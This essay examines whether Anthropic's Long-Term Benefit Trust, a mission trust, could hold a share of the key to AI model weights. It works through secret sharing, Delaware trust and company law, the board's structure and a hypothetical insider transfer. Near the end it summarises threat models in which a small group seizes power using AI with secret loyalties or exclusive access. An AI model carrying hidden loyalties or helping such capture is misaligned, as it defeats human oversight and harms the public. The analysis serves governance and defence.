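# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Mission Trusts as Custodians of AI Model Weights

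## Model weights, key shares and purpose trusts

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a body of up to five trustees that holds a special share in Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 to help hold the company to its mission, which is to develop advanced AI carefully and in a way that benefits humanity over the long term. The share, called Class T, lets the trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors, and eventually a majority of them. A trust or foundation that holds control rights in a company to help keep it to its mission is called a mission trust.

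A mission trust could in principle also hold a share of the cryptographic key that unlocks a company's AI models, so that the company's management could not unlock a model alone. This would be a new role for Anthropic's Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written in 2023 by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the Trust, lists its powers as electing directors, receiving advance notice of certain board actions and having access to company information. It does not list custody of keys. Whether the role would suit a mission trust depends partly on what a key can protect and partly on what trust law and company law already provide.

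### Model weights and why nobody can recall a copy

A present-day AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which software adjusts repeatedly during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the final weights and enough computers can run the model.

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about how to protect weights. It studied weights rather than training data or software because they contain the results of the whole development effort in one file. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words at the time. Besides the weights and computers, a thief would need only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts),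 and might be able to infer it from the weights.

The owner of stolen weights still has the original, so the theft may go unnoticed. The thief can copy the file onto machines that the owner cannot find and no court order reaches. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its notes point to a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from Mistral in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. The two statements are compatible, since a leak by someone with access is not a break-in. The lack of confirmed thefts is also weak evidence of safety, because both a successful thief and an embarrassed victim have good reason to keep quiet.

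The theft of model weights can do more than financial harm. A company that offers its model over the internet can refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief who runs the model privately can drop these safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the thief has no reputation, legal position or customer base to lose by doing so.

Guarding the weights also has limits, because it does not protect the know-how behind AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines this know-how, which sits in code, documents and people's heads and can pass to a rival in a short conversation. However, a rival with only the know-how still has to pay for the training, an expense that stealing the weights would avoid.

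### How security concentrates control

The usual way to guard against theft is to reduce the number of people who can access the weights. Many teams work on a large model, so many people gain access to it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore makes "least privilege" its first line of defence, which means that people have access only while their work requires it.

Encryption goes further by scrambling the file with a key, a long number without which the weights are useless. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which describes a file format for distributing encrypted models, assumes an attacker who has the entire file and can study it with any available tool. Without the key, recovering anything useful should take more computation than the attacker could ever perform. The paper also assumes that the service handing out the keys is trustworthy, and leaves the protection of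 that service out of scope. This assumption matters because encryption replaces the problem of guarding terabytes of data with that of guarding one small key, and whoever controls that key controls access to the model.

Specialists want more protection of this kind. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, and its ten most important priorities include two hardware measures for protecting weights. Confidential computing, which keeps the weights inside a sealed part of the processor while the model runs, ranked fourth. A purpose-built, tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth. Some of the authors work for firms that sell AI security services, but the overlaps they disclose are mainly in auditing, attack testing and the oversight of AI agents. The ranking records expert opinion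 about what would be valuable and does not establish that either measure would work at full scale.

Each of these measures is sensible against thieves, but each also reduces the number of people a leader would need to win over to misuse the model. A leader who would have to rely on the silence of many people when hundreds of employees can reach the weights has to win over only three when three can, and may be one of them. Insider capture is the use of a company's AI by its own leaders or staff to gain power that no one else can check. Access controls do little to prevent it when the people attempting it administer the controls. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting against insider threats, but that term usually refers to disloyal employees rather than a chief executive who gives an improper order to loyal staff.

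### Splitting a key: a worked example

Secret sharing lets a small group control a key without leaving the decision to one person. It splits the key into n pieces, called key shares, so that any k of them can rebuild the key and fewer than k are useless, where k is the threshold. A keyholder is a person or body that holds a key share and decides whether to use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Its central idea comes from school geometry, where it takes two points to fix a straight line because a line through only one point can tilt in any direction.

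Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it (k = 2, n = 3). The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11. Thus 13 becomes 2, and −4 becomes 7. The person who sets up the scheme draws a slope at random from the numbers 0 to 10. Here the draw gives 3, and the line is

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The three shares are the points at x = 1, 2 and 3:

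- f(1) = 10, which gives the share (1, 10)
- f(2) = 13 ≡ 2, which gives the share (2, 2)
- f(3) = 16 ≡ 5, which gives the share (3, 5)

The organiser hands out the shares and destroys the line and the secret. Any two keyholders can then work out the slope between their points and follow the line back to x = 0:

- From (1, 10) and (2, 2): the slope is 2 − 10 = −8 ≡ 3, and the secret is 10 − 3 = 7.
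- From (2, 2) and (3, 5): the slope is 5 − 2 = 3, and the secret is 2 − 2 × 3 = −4 ≡ 7.
- From (1, 10) and (3, 5): the slope is (5 − 10) / (3 − 1) = −5/2. Since −5 ≡ 6, this is 6/2 = 3, and the secret is again 10 − 3 = 7.

A keyholder who has only (1, 10) knows that the secret plus the slope equals 10, modulo 11. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 7, the slope would be 3. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one slope, and the organiser was equally likely to draw any slope. All eleven secrets therefore remain as likely as they were before the keyholder saw the share. The same reasoning works for the other two shares, because 11 is prime and division by 2 or 3 modulo 11 always has exactly one answer. One share contains no information about the secret, so extra computing power does not help. In this respect secret sharing is stronger than ordinary encryption,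 which an attacker with unlimited computing power could break.

Real systems use a prime number larger than any possible key, so that guessing is infeasible. For a higher threshold, they replace the line with a curve. Three points determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1.

### The power to unlock and the power to block

Any group holding k of the n key shares can unlock the weights. A group can also prevent unlocking by withholding its shares. If it withholds b shares, the others have n − b, which is too few if n − b is less than k. Blocking therefore takes at least n − k + 1 shares.

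| Scheme | Shares needed to unlock | Shares needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

The number of shares needed to unlock the weights and the number needed to block unlocking always add up to n + 1, so a scheme that makes blocking easier makes unlocking harder by the same amount. A mission trust with one share in a 2-of-3 scheme can neither unlock nor block on its own, and if the company's management holds the other two shares, the trust's share gives it no control over the weights. A single share amounts to a veto only when the threshold equals the total number of shares. But in a 3-of-3 scheme, losing one share locks the weights permanently unless someone has kept a backup, which must also be guarded.

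Secret sharing also protects the key only until the shares are combined. Whoever combines them sees the whole key and could keep it unless the hardware prevents this, so the practical design of custody matters as much as the choice of k and n.

### Trusts and the missing beneficiary

A keyholder needs a reason to use its share well and someone who can hold it to account. In an ordinary trust, the law provides both. A settlor transfers property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but must manage it for a beneficiary. For example, a grandmother might transfer stock to a lawyer to hold for her grandson until he turns 25. If the lawyer spends the dividends on personal purchases, the grandson can sue. The trust document, which for the Trust is the Trust Agreement, sets out what the trustee may and may not do.

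A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so it has no beneficiary who can sue to enforce it. Common law judges long refused to recognise most such trusts for this reason. They made an exception for charitable trusts, because a public official, usually the attorney general, could sue on the public's behalf, and they tolerated a few small private purposes such as the upkeep of a grave. A trust to keep a profit-making company to its mission does not fit comfortably within either exception.

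American states have dealt with this by statute, some more generously than others. Oregon State Bar (2025) describes purpose trusts as a tool for owners who want a business to serve its employees, customers and community after they have gone. It adds that the relevant section of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many states have copied, contains restrictions. One is a time limit, 21 years in the model text, which makes a trust under that section poorly suited to a mission that is supposed to last.

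Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, has gone further. Under section 3556 of title 12 of its code, a trust for any declared purpose is valid if the purpose is possible to achieve, even when the trust is not charitable and has no identifiable beneficiary. Morley and colleagues describe the Trust as a common law trust that relies on this section. "Common law" here means that the Trust was formed by an agreement rather than by a filing under Delaware's separate statute for business trusts. The Trust is not a separate legal person, so the trustees themselves hold the Class T share. They have the ordinary duties of trustees under the common law, and section 3556 allows the Trust to exist without a beneficiary.

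Removing the objection does not produce someone who will sue. The older text, as in the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), already allowed the terms of a trust to appoint a person to enforce it, with a court appointment as the fallback. In August 2025 the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* rewrote the section and gave this person a name, the enforcer. The Act applies to trusts "whenever created", so it covers the Trust as well. The present rules on enforcement are as follows:

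- The terms of the trust may name an enforcer. If there is none who is willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company and trust disputes, may appoint one.
- A person with an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest" may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise.
- The trust's terms may give the enforcer, or someone else, the exclusive right to sue.
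- An enforcer owes fiduciary duties, that is, legal duties of loyalty and care, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise.

These rules leave much to the trust's drafter and give the public almost no way to enforce the trust. Where the purpose is the benefit of humanity, almost everyone's interest in it looks like a general public interest, so an ordinary citizen probably could not even ask for an enforcer. The drafter can rule out public enforcement completely by giving others an exclusive right to sue. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's Trust Agreement gives the right of enforcement to the company and to groups of its stockholders that have held enough stock for long enough. They have an obvious motive to sue trustees who obstruct the business. They have less obvious reason to sue trustees who do nothing while the business neglects its mission, although the statute does not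 prevent them from doing so.

Delaware law is firmer about the purpose itself. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) allows changes to the purpose only under court supervision, for instance when the purpose has become unlawful, or by written consent while the settlor is alive. Since the 2025 Act, a change by consent to a trust without beneficiaries requires every serving enforcer to agree in writing, or confirm in writing that they do not object, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. Enforcers may therefore be able to block such a change as well as sue, which makes the choice of enforcer more important.

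The property of a purpose trust may be applied only to its intended use. If a court accepted that a secret number is property, this rule would bind the trustees in handling a key share, as it does in handling stock. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Delaware also amended its rules on how several fiduciaries exercise a joint power or dissent from its exercise. Five trustees who held one key share together would need those rules to be clear.

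### Directors, share classes and the balancing duty

The Trust's actual power comes from company law. Stockholders own a corporation, but the board of directors they elect runs it, mostly by choosing and supervising the chief executive and other officers.

A corporation's charter (in Delaware, the certificate of incorporation) can create classes of shares with different rights. One class might have ten votes a share, another none, and a third the right to fill particular board seats. Voting power therefore need not match financial stake. The Class T share has little financial value but is important because it carries the right to fill board seats. If one class alone elects a director, Delaware law allows only that class to remove the director without cause. However, these arrangements depend on the charter, which can be changed.

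Directors do not take orders from those who elected them. They owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders as a whole. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the greatest long-term value for stockholders, and may consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. It is uncertain whether such a director could lawfully give up profit purely for the sake of humanity.

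Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form that Delaware introduced in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. For thirteen years, no Delaware court ruled directly on what that duty meant.

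The first decision came on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a student-loan company and public benefit corporation, was running short of cash, and two of its lenders offered a rescue that could raise their holding from about 25% to nearly 85% of the stock. A committee of independent directors accepted after taking advice and looking for other offers. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not tested the market properly. In an ordinary corporation, the directors would have had to pursue the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. The court held that this single aim does not fit a board that must balance three interests, and it dismissed the claim.

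Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the ruling as confirming that such boards have "significant protection and flexibility". Simmerman was one of the lawyers who designed the Trust, but Greco and Guarnera, at a different firm, reach much the same view. The protection comes from a statutory safe harbour, under which directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not by itself make a director interested. The court left open whether it might examine a sale of control more closely in a future case.

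Although the board has flexibility, directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because the charter names a public benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. They must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, either 2% of the shares or $2 million in stock, whichever is less. In a listed company with a market value of $100 billion, $2 million is 0.002% of the stock, so a single wealthy investor could bring a case but would still face the safe harbour. The stockholders in *Drakes Landing* were complaining about money. The ruling gives directors room to put the mission ahead of profit, but gives little guidance on boards that put profit ahead of the mission. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it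 need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require that.

### Electing directors and holding a key

The right to elect directors is broad, because a board majority can eventually change almost anything about the company, including its leadership, safety policy and budget. But it works slowly and through other people. Suppose a chief executive orders a use of the company's most capable model that the trustees regard as a betrayal of the mission. The trustees have to learn of it, agree among themselves, and remove or replace directors. The new directors then have to meet, form their own judgment under their own duties, and overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and the model can keep running until they do.

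If unlocking the weights required a key share held by the trustees, they could prevent it by withholding the share, whatever the company's board had resolved and without a lawsuit or stockholder vote. But this would not affect weights that were already running or copies made earlier. The trustees could also stop a model that hospitals or other customers depend on, but they could not order the company to do something better instead.

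Consent has been tested as a technical requirement. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, supplied confidential questions about biology. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, placed both inside a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that kept each side's material hidden from the other. Each side could approve or deny the computations, and neither had to trust the other's promise about what would happen to its data. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. The trial covered the evaluation of a model, not the custody of its weights, and it did not run at the scale of the largest systems.

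The two powers can also interfere with each other. A k-of-n scheme counts shares on the assumption that each keyholder decides independently. If a mission trust holds one share, and the directors it elects choose the person who holds another, the same five trustees may control two of the shares in a 2-of-3 scheme. They could then unlock the weights themselves and block anyone else from doing so.

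## The Trust's powers over Anthropic

The trustees have influence over Anthropic's model weights through the company's board. How much influence they have depends on how many directors they elect and whether they learn of a problem early enough for those directors to act.

### From the Series C financing to a board majority

Anthropic had planned such a body since 2021, when its Series A investment documents provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee that was not due to elect a director until 2023. According to Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the Trust, the company spent the time in between testing and improving the legal design and considering whom to appoint.

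When its Series C funding round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which it issued only to the Trust. It also created a board seat for Series C and later investors, so the Trust and these investors each began with the right to choose one director.

According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees would elect one of the five directors at first, then two and finally three, with each increase following either a set period or a fundraising milestone. A comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes one such milestone from the charter. It ran from the date on which the board "determines" that the company has raised $6 billion in total. The board therefore had some say over when the milestone took effect, but it could not postpone the Trust's majority indefinitely, because Anthropic had promised one within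 four years regardless.

Anthropic said it increased the Trust's powers gradually because it regarded the Trust as an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes. It also believed that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more as its effects on society grow. A drawback was that the trustees had the least power while the company was forming its habits and choosing its largest investors.

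The board has since grown to seven, so a majority now takes four directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, dates the Trust's right to elect four directors to February 2026. The Trust had filled all four seats by May. When the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board. In practice, the Trust soon lost that majority, because Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May and left his seat empty.

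The Trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one. The class carried a very small financial claim in 2023 and now carries none. Neither change affects the Trust's right to elect directors.

### The board of seven

Anthropic rewrote much of its structure for its stock market listing. It described the new structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. The registration took effect the next day, when Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share and announced that trading on Nasdaq would begin on 19 November.

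Zinner reports that, under the final prospectus, the Trust elects four directors and stockholders elect three in a general vote. The co-founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote.

| Director in October 2026 | Who elected the seat then | Who elects it since the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common stockholders | General stockholder vote |
| Daniela Amodei, president and chair | Common stockholders | General stockholder vote |
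| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred stockholders | General stockholder vote |
| Reed Hastings, lead independent director | The Trust | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | The Trust | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | The Trust | The Trust |
| Vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May | The Trust | The Trust |

The names come from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post of 7 October that worked through the charter then in force. The registration statement and press coverage of it confirm the entries for the Amodeis and the three sitting Trust directors as of late October. The entries for Razavi and the vacant seat come only from loops, and either could have changed at the listing.

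One of the Trust's seats is vacant, so its directors hold only three of the six occupied seats. Anthropic describes the Class T directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, which means a majority of the seats, whether or not anyone occupies them. If the company later added seats for others, this wording would entitle the Trust to more seats as well, but it does not give the Trust's directors a majority of the votes while one of their seats is empty. Under the October charter, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If the Trust's directors had all voted against the other three, they would therefore have lost.

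The trustees can end this weakness by filling the seat, though Zinner notes that one of the Trust's four seats requires an additional approval. Without that approval, the trustees can fill only three seats, one short of a majority.

Until recently, even the four directors elected by the Trust might not have been able to approve some matters alone. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required either 61% of the directors or the preferred stockholders' director to approve certain matters, which were listed in a confidential agreement. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, so the Trust's four would have needed the vote of a director the Trust had not elected. The September 2026 charter no longer contained this rule, but the investors probably still had some rights under a separate agreement, which was not public.

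Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but the directors they choose may have one. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, holds 9,410 restricted stock units, worth about $781,000 at the offer price. A charitable fund he set up also expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering. His personal holding is small relative to his wealth, and companies commonly pay directors in stock. Still, owning stock gives a director a reason to care about its price that the trustees don't have.

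The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, names two of the Trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. It also reports that because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement of an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

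The trustees can remove Class T directors as well as elect them, which gives them influence over a director between elections. A planned change to the board could weaken that influence. Once most of the co-founders have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. In Delaware, stockholders can remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. If the staggering extends to the Trust's directors, the trustees will need an express exception in the charter to keep their current removal power.

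### Information, advice and advance notice

To use their votes well, the trustees need to know what the company is doing. Under an agreement with Anthropic, they may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues call this power broad, but the company may, for example, withhold confidential customer information or decline a request whose cost would clearly be unreasonable and far greater than the benefit to the Trust. The first exception could cause difficulty in a dispute about weights, since a company that had passed a model to a customer might treat the details as confidential customer information.

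When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee, Anthropic said the trustees also advise its board and leaders on critical decisions, especially those about the risks and social effects of AI. Their advice carries more weight than an ordinary consultant's because they elect most of the board, but the company is free to reject it.

The Trust's power most relevant to the weights is its right to advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business. Anthropic's 2023 announcement placed this right among the "protective provisions" of the Class T stock. In venture finance, protective provisions usually let investors veto certain company actions, but the Trust's provisions, as Anthropic described them, require only that the trustees be notified.

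The October 2026 charter required the company to notify the Trust before certain actions, including transferring a majority of its shares and, in loops' paraphrase, "transferring a sufficiently capable model". The post does not explain how the charter measured capability or how far in advance the company had to give notice. A month's notice would give the trustees time to replace a director, but with only a day they could do very little.

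Once notified, the trustees can ask questions, object, and urge the directors to stop the transfer. If the directors will not act, the trustees can begin to replace them. loops presumes this was the provision's purpose. But the transfer does not have to wait while the trustees consider it, and it does not require their consent.

The notice right also has gaps in protecting against insider capture. An executive could misuse a model on Anthropic's own computers without transferring it to anyone. Morley and colleagues describe the right as covering certain key actions "by the board", so a transfer an executive arranged without a board decision might not trigger it. Anyone trying to conceal a transfer would also have a reason not to send the notice. The right is better suited to open business deals, such as selling or licensing a model, than to secret ones.

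It is unconfirmed whether the right to receive notice survived the listing. Anthropic replaced the October charter with a new one, which introduced the Class F share. In the opening summary of its registration statement, the company says the Class T stock carries the power to elect and remove directors but no vote on matters submitted to stockholders generally. A right to receive notice is not a vote, so this description would be accurate whether or not the right survived. Until the right is confirmed in the text of the new charter, it is safer to assume that the trustees may have to rely on their general right to request information.

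### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The Trust also has a role under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will assess the dangers of its models and what safeguards it will apply. Under an earlier version, Anthropic consulted the trustees about changes to the policy before the board approved them. It also sent the trustees a report on a new model's capabilities and another on the safeguards before going ahead with the model.

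Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the trustees can now reportedly request an external review of the company's risk reports, approve the choice of reviewers and receive regular safety briefings. Approving the reviewers may be the most useful of these powers, because a company that chooses its own examiners can favour lenient ones, while the trustees hold no stock that would lose value after a harsh review. If a review covered the protection of weights, it could also give the trustees technical evidence that they would struggle to gather themselves.

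These rights are less secure than the right to elect directors, which is in the charter. The company can revise its own policy, as it did in February. The Trust's directors could defend the trustees' role when the board considers a revision, but only while they hold a majority and agree with one another. The reviewers examine and report, but the company decides what to do with their findings.

### What the Trust cannot do

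According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the prospectus gives the trustees authority over the composition of the board but no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The board can dismiss him as chief executive, but he would remain a director because his board seat is filled by the general stockholder vote.

The trustees cannot give orders to staff either. Financial Express notes that the Trust does not manage daily operations, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the trustees to focus on extreme events and long-range questions. For example, it suggested they could ensure that the company's leaders had an incentive to prioritize protecting future models from attacks by nation states over speed to market. This example concerns the security of model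 weights, which the trustees would pursue by choosing directors who care about security, without setting the rules themselves.

The Class T share has no vote on matters put to stockholders generally, such as stockholder proposals and the election of the other three directors. The Trust can still influence a sale of the company, which would include the weights, because a Delaware board must normally approve a merger before the stockholders vote on it. But this influence again depends on the judgment of the directors the Trust elects.

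The trustees' known powers do not cover the weights or their keys. The closest is the right to request "resources" appropriate to the Trust's purpose. A trustee could argue that a key share is such a resource, but the argument looks weak under the current agreement, because a right to request help with the trustees' existing work is quite different from a right to control a company's most valuable asset. Giving the trustees a key share would therefore require separate written terms.

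### From the trustees to the weights

A hypothetical case shows how these powers would work together. Suppose a future chief executive of Anthropic agrees to let a business partner copy the weights of the company's most capable model to its own data centre, without the safeguards company policy calls for. An engineer thinks this is wrong and tells a trustee on Monday morning. The copying is due to begin that night. At ten gigabits a second, a two-terabyte file would take about 27 minutes to copy.

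The trustee has to find out whether the story is true. If the notice right still exists and the company has complied with it, the trustees already know about the plan. Otherwise they must ask for information from the company, whose chief executive approved the transfer. The company may answer slowly or claim that the partner's affairs are confidential. It may also insist that the transfer is an ordinary commercial arrangement, which could be true, since companies do run their models in other companies' data centres.

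The trustees then have to agree. There were four of them when Anthropic filed the final prospectus, with a fifth position vacant. If they decide by majority, as they do when they appoint a new trustee, three of the four must support any action, and a two-two split blocks it. The Trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution, but its narrow duties serve to keep the Trust under Delaware law, and it would not break a tie. The Trust's documents also require the trustees to consult the company on certain key matters. If this action is one of them, the consultation takes time and alerts the chief executive.

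Three trustees agree by the afternoon and telephone the directors whom the Trust elected. They would naturally call the members of the safety and risk committee and the lead independent director. The trustees can present their evidence and ask for a board meeting, but they cannot tell anyone how to vote. A conscientious director may reasonably want to hear the chief executive's side before deciding, which would cause further delay.

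Calling the meeting may itself be difficult. In Delaware, directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent, so the chief executive could prevent this by refusing to sign. A quorum is a majority of all seats, or four of seven, unless the company's bylaws set a different number. Four Trust directors could therefore meet on their own. If one Trust seat were empty, the remaining three would need at least one non-Trust director to attend, and the non-Trust directors could prevent a valid meeting by staying away.

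If all seven seats are full and everyone attends, four votes are enough to stop the transfer. The Trust's directors have exactly four, so all of them must vote to stop it. If a seat is empty and the vote is three to three, the result depends on whether the tie-break rule still applies after the listing and whether the chief executive has a conflict of interest. He has a personal interest in defending his decision, but he might argue that only a financial interest counts as a conflict. The company's lawyers, who normally take instructions from management, would have to advise on this at short notice.

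If their directors refuse to act, the trustees can take the stronger step of removing a reluctant director and electing someone else. They need a candidate who is willing to join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies during a crisis, and the search can be slow. Kreps's seat had been empty for more than four months when loops wrote in October. If the trustees remove a director before a successor is ready, they lose a vote until the seat is filled. If that seat is the one that needs an additional approval, they have to wait for the approval too. Anyone who disputes the removal can ask the Court of Chancery to decide who the rightful directors are. The court can hear such cases quickly, but even then they take weeks.

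If the board votes to stop the transfer, it instructs the chief executive, who may comply. If the chief executive refuses, the board has to appoint a new one, who then has to give the order to the head of security. The security staff may by then have received contradictory instructions from two people who both claim to be in charge, and they would probably ask the company's lawyers which of them to obey.

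Staff and investors can also resist a board that has acted lawfully. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff led to his return five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that the same could not happen at Anthropic. The two companies have different structures, but Anthropic's staff also own stock and can threaten to leave, and the charter does not oblige them to stay.

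The quickest response in this case might be a telephone call rather than a vote. A member of the safety committee could call the head of security on Monday afternoon and ask for the transfer to wait until the board has looked at it. One director has no authority to order this, but a cautious head of security might well agree, knowing that the board could soon order it. Much of the Trust's practical influence may work this way, through the expectation that its directors could act. Here it depends on whether the head of security is willing to delay a chief executive's instruction because one director asked.

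If the head of security agrees, the staff can withdraw the partner's access and close the connection before the copying starts. If the order arrives on Tuesday morning, the partner will already have the file. Anthropic can then demand that the partner delete it and go to court if the partner refuses, but it can't reliably check that every copy has been deleted.

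## Three views on a mission trust as keyholder

In the Monday-night transfer, a key share could have let the trustees stop the copying by withholding their share, provided the weights were still locked and the threshold was high enough that the other keyholders couldn't unlock them alone. It would also have given a few outsiders power over a product that many people depend on. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what sort of keyholder a mission trust would be.

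Nobody appears to have argued in print about whether a mission trust should hold the keys to AI model weights. Lawyers and scholars have written a good deal about whether such a trust should choose a company's directors, and some of their reasoning also applies to holding keys. The cases for a mission trust as keyholder, against it, and for giving it a smaller role therefore each rely partly on inference.

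### The case for a mission trust

1. Unlocking a powerful model can harm people who have no contract with the company and no way to charge it for the harm. Anthropic holds this about AI companies' decisions in general.
2. People who gain money or power from a model have a reason to unlock it when they should not. Anthropic holds the part about money. The part about power comes from Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who study the risk that a small group could use AI to seize control of a country.
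3. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and have a legal duty to a purpose that includes the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic makes both claims about the Trust, and Morley and colleagues make the second.
4. A trust outlasts any executive, so its duty survives a change of leadership. The business author Eric Ries holds this about the Trust.
5. A keyholder with these qualities will refuse improper requests more reliably than the company's managers would. This is an inference.

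The conclusion, that a mission trust is a good keyholder, is also an inference.

Anthropic's reasoning starts from externalities, the effects, good or bad, that a deal has on people who did not agree to it. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public cannot. The usual ways of holding directors to account also favour stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic concluded that the greater the externalities, the less these arrangements protect the public. It therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one that votes on directors but does not gain when the share price rises.

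That phrase is Anthropic's own. Morley and colleagues make a more practical argument. Anthropic's founders believed that laws and social norms did not yet constrain AI as they do other powerful technologies, and that a company could lead on safety only if it succeeded commercially. They therefore wanted a legal structure that would commit the company to safety without giving up profit. Morley and colleagues are the lawyers who designed the Trust for Anthropic, so they know it well but are not neutral judges of it.

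The concern about profit applies easily to keys, though neither text mentions them. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that getting the best model to market early brings a clear economic advantage, while more time for testing gives more confidence that a launch is safe. He did not want the company to be "railroaded" into launching a model it was unsure about. If a finished model stayed locked until the trustees released their share of the key, an early launch would need the agreement of trustees who gained nothing from it.

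The concern about power comes from a different source, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who might refuse. AI systems that could do this work would remove that need. The paper describes three dangers: leaders might deploy AI systems openly loyal to them, someone might build secret loyalties into a model, and a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

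A key share would help mainly against exclusive access, because an outside keyholder would restore one person who could refuse. It would do little against secret loyalties, because the trustees would probably approve unlocking a model that behaved normally in tests. Davidson and his co-authors want several independent parties to have access to advanced AI and oversight of its use, but making a mission trust one of those parties goes further than that.

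The Trust's duty to a public purpose is weaker than it looks. The Trust's purpose mirrors the company's, which includes stockholders' returns, so the trustees must balance the two. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, point out that the trustees never have to ignore investors and could always choose to favour them. A trustee who released a key share for commercial reasons would therefore probably not breach the duty. A separate custody agreement could set a stricter duty, like the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires directors to consider only the mission in matters of safety and security.

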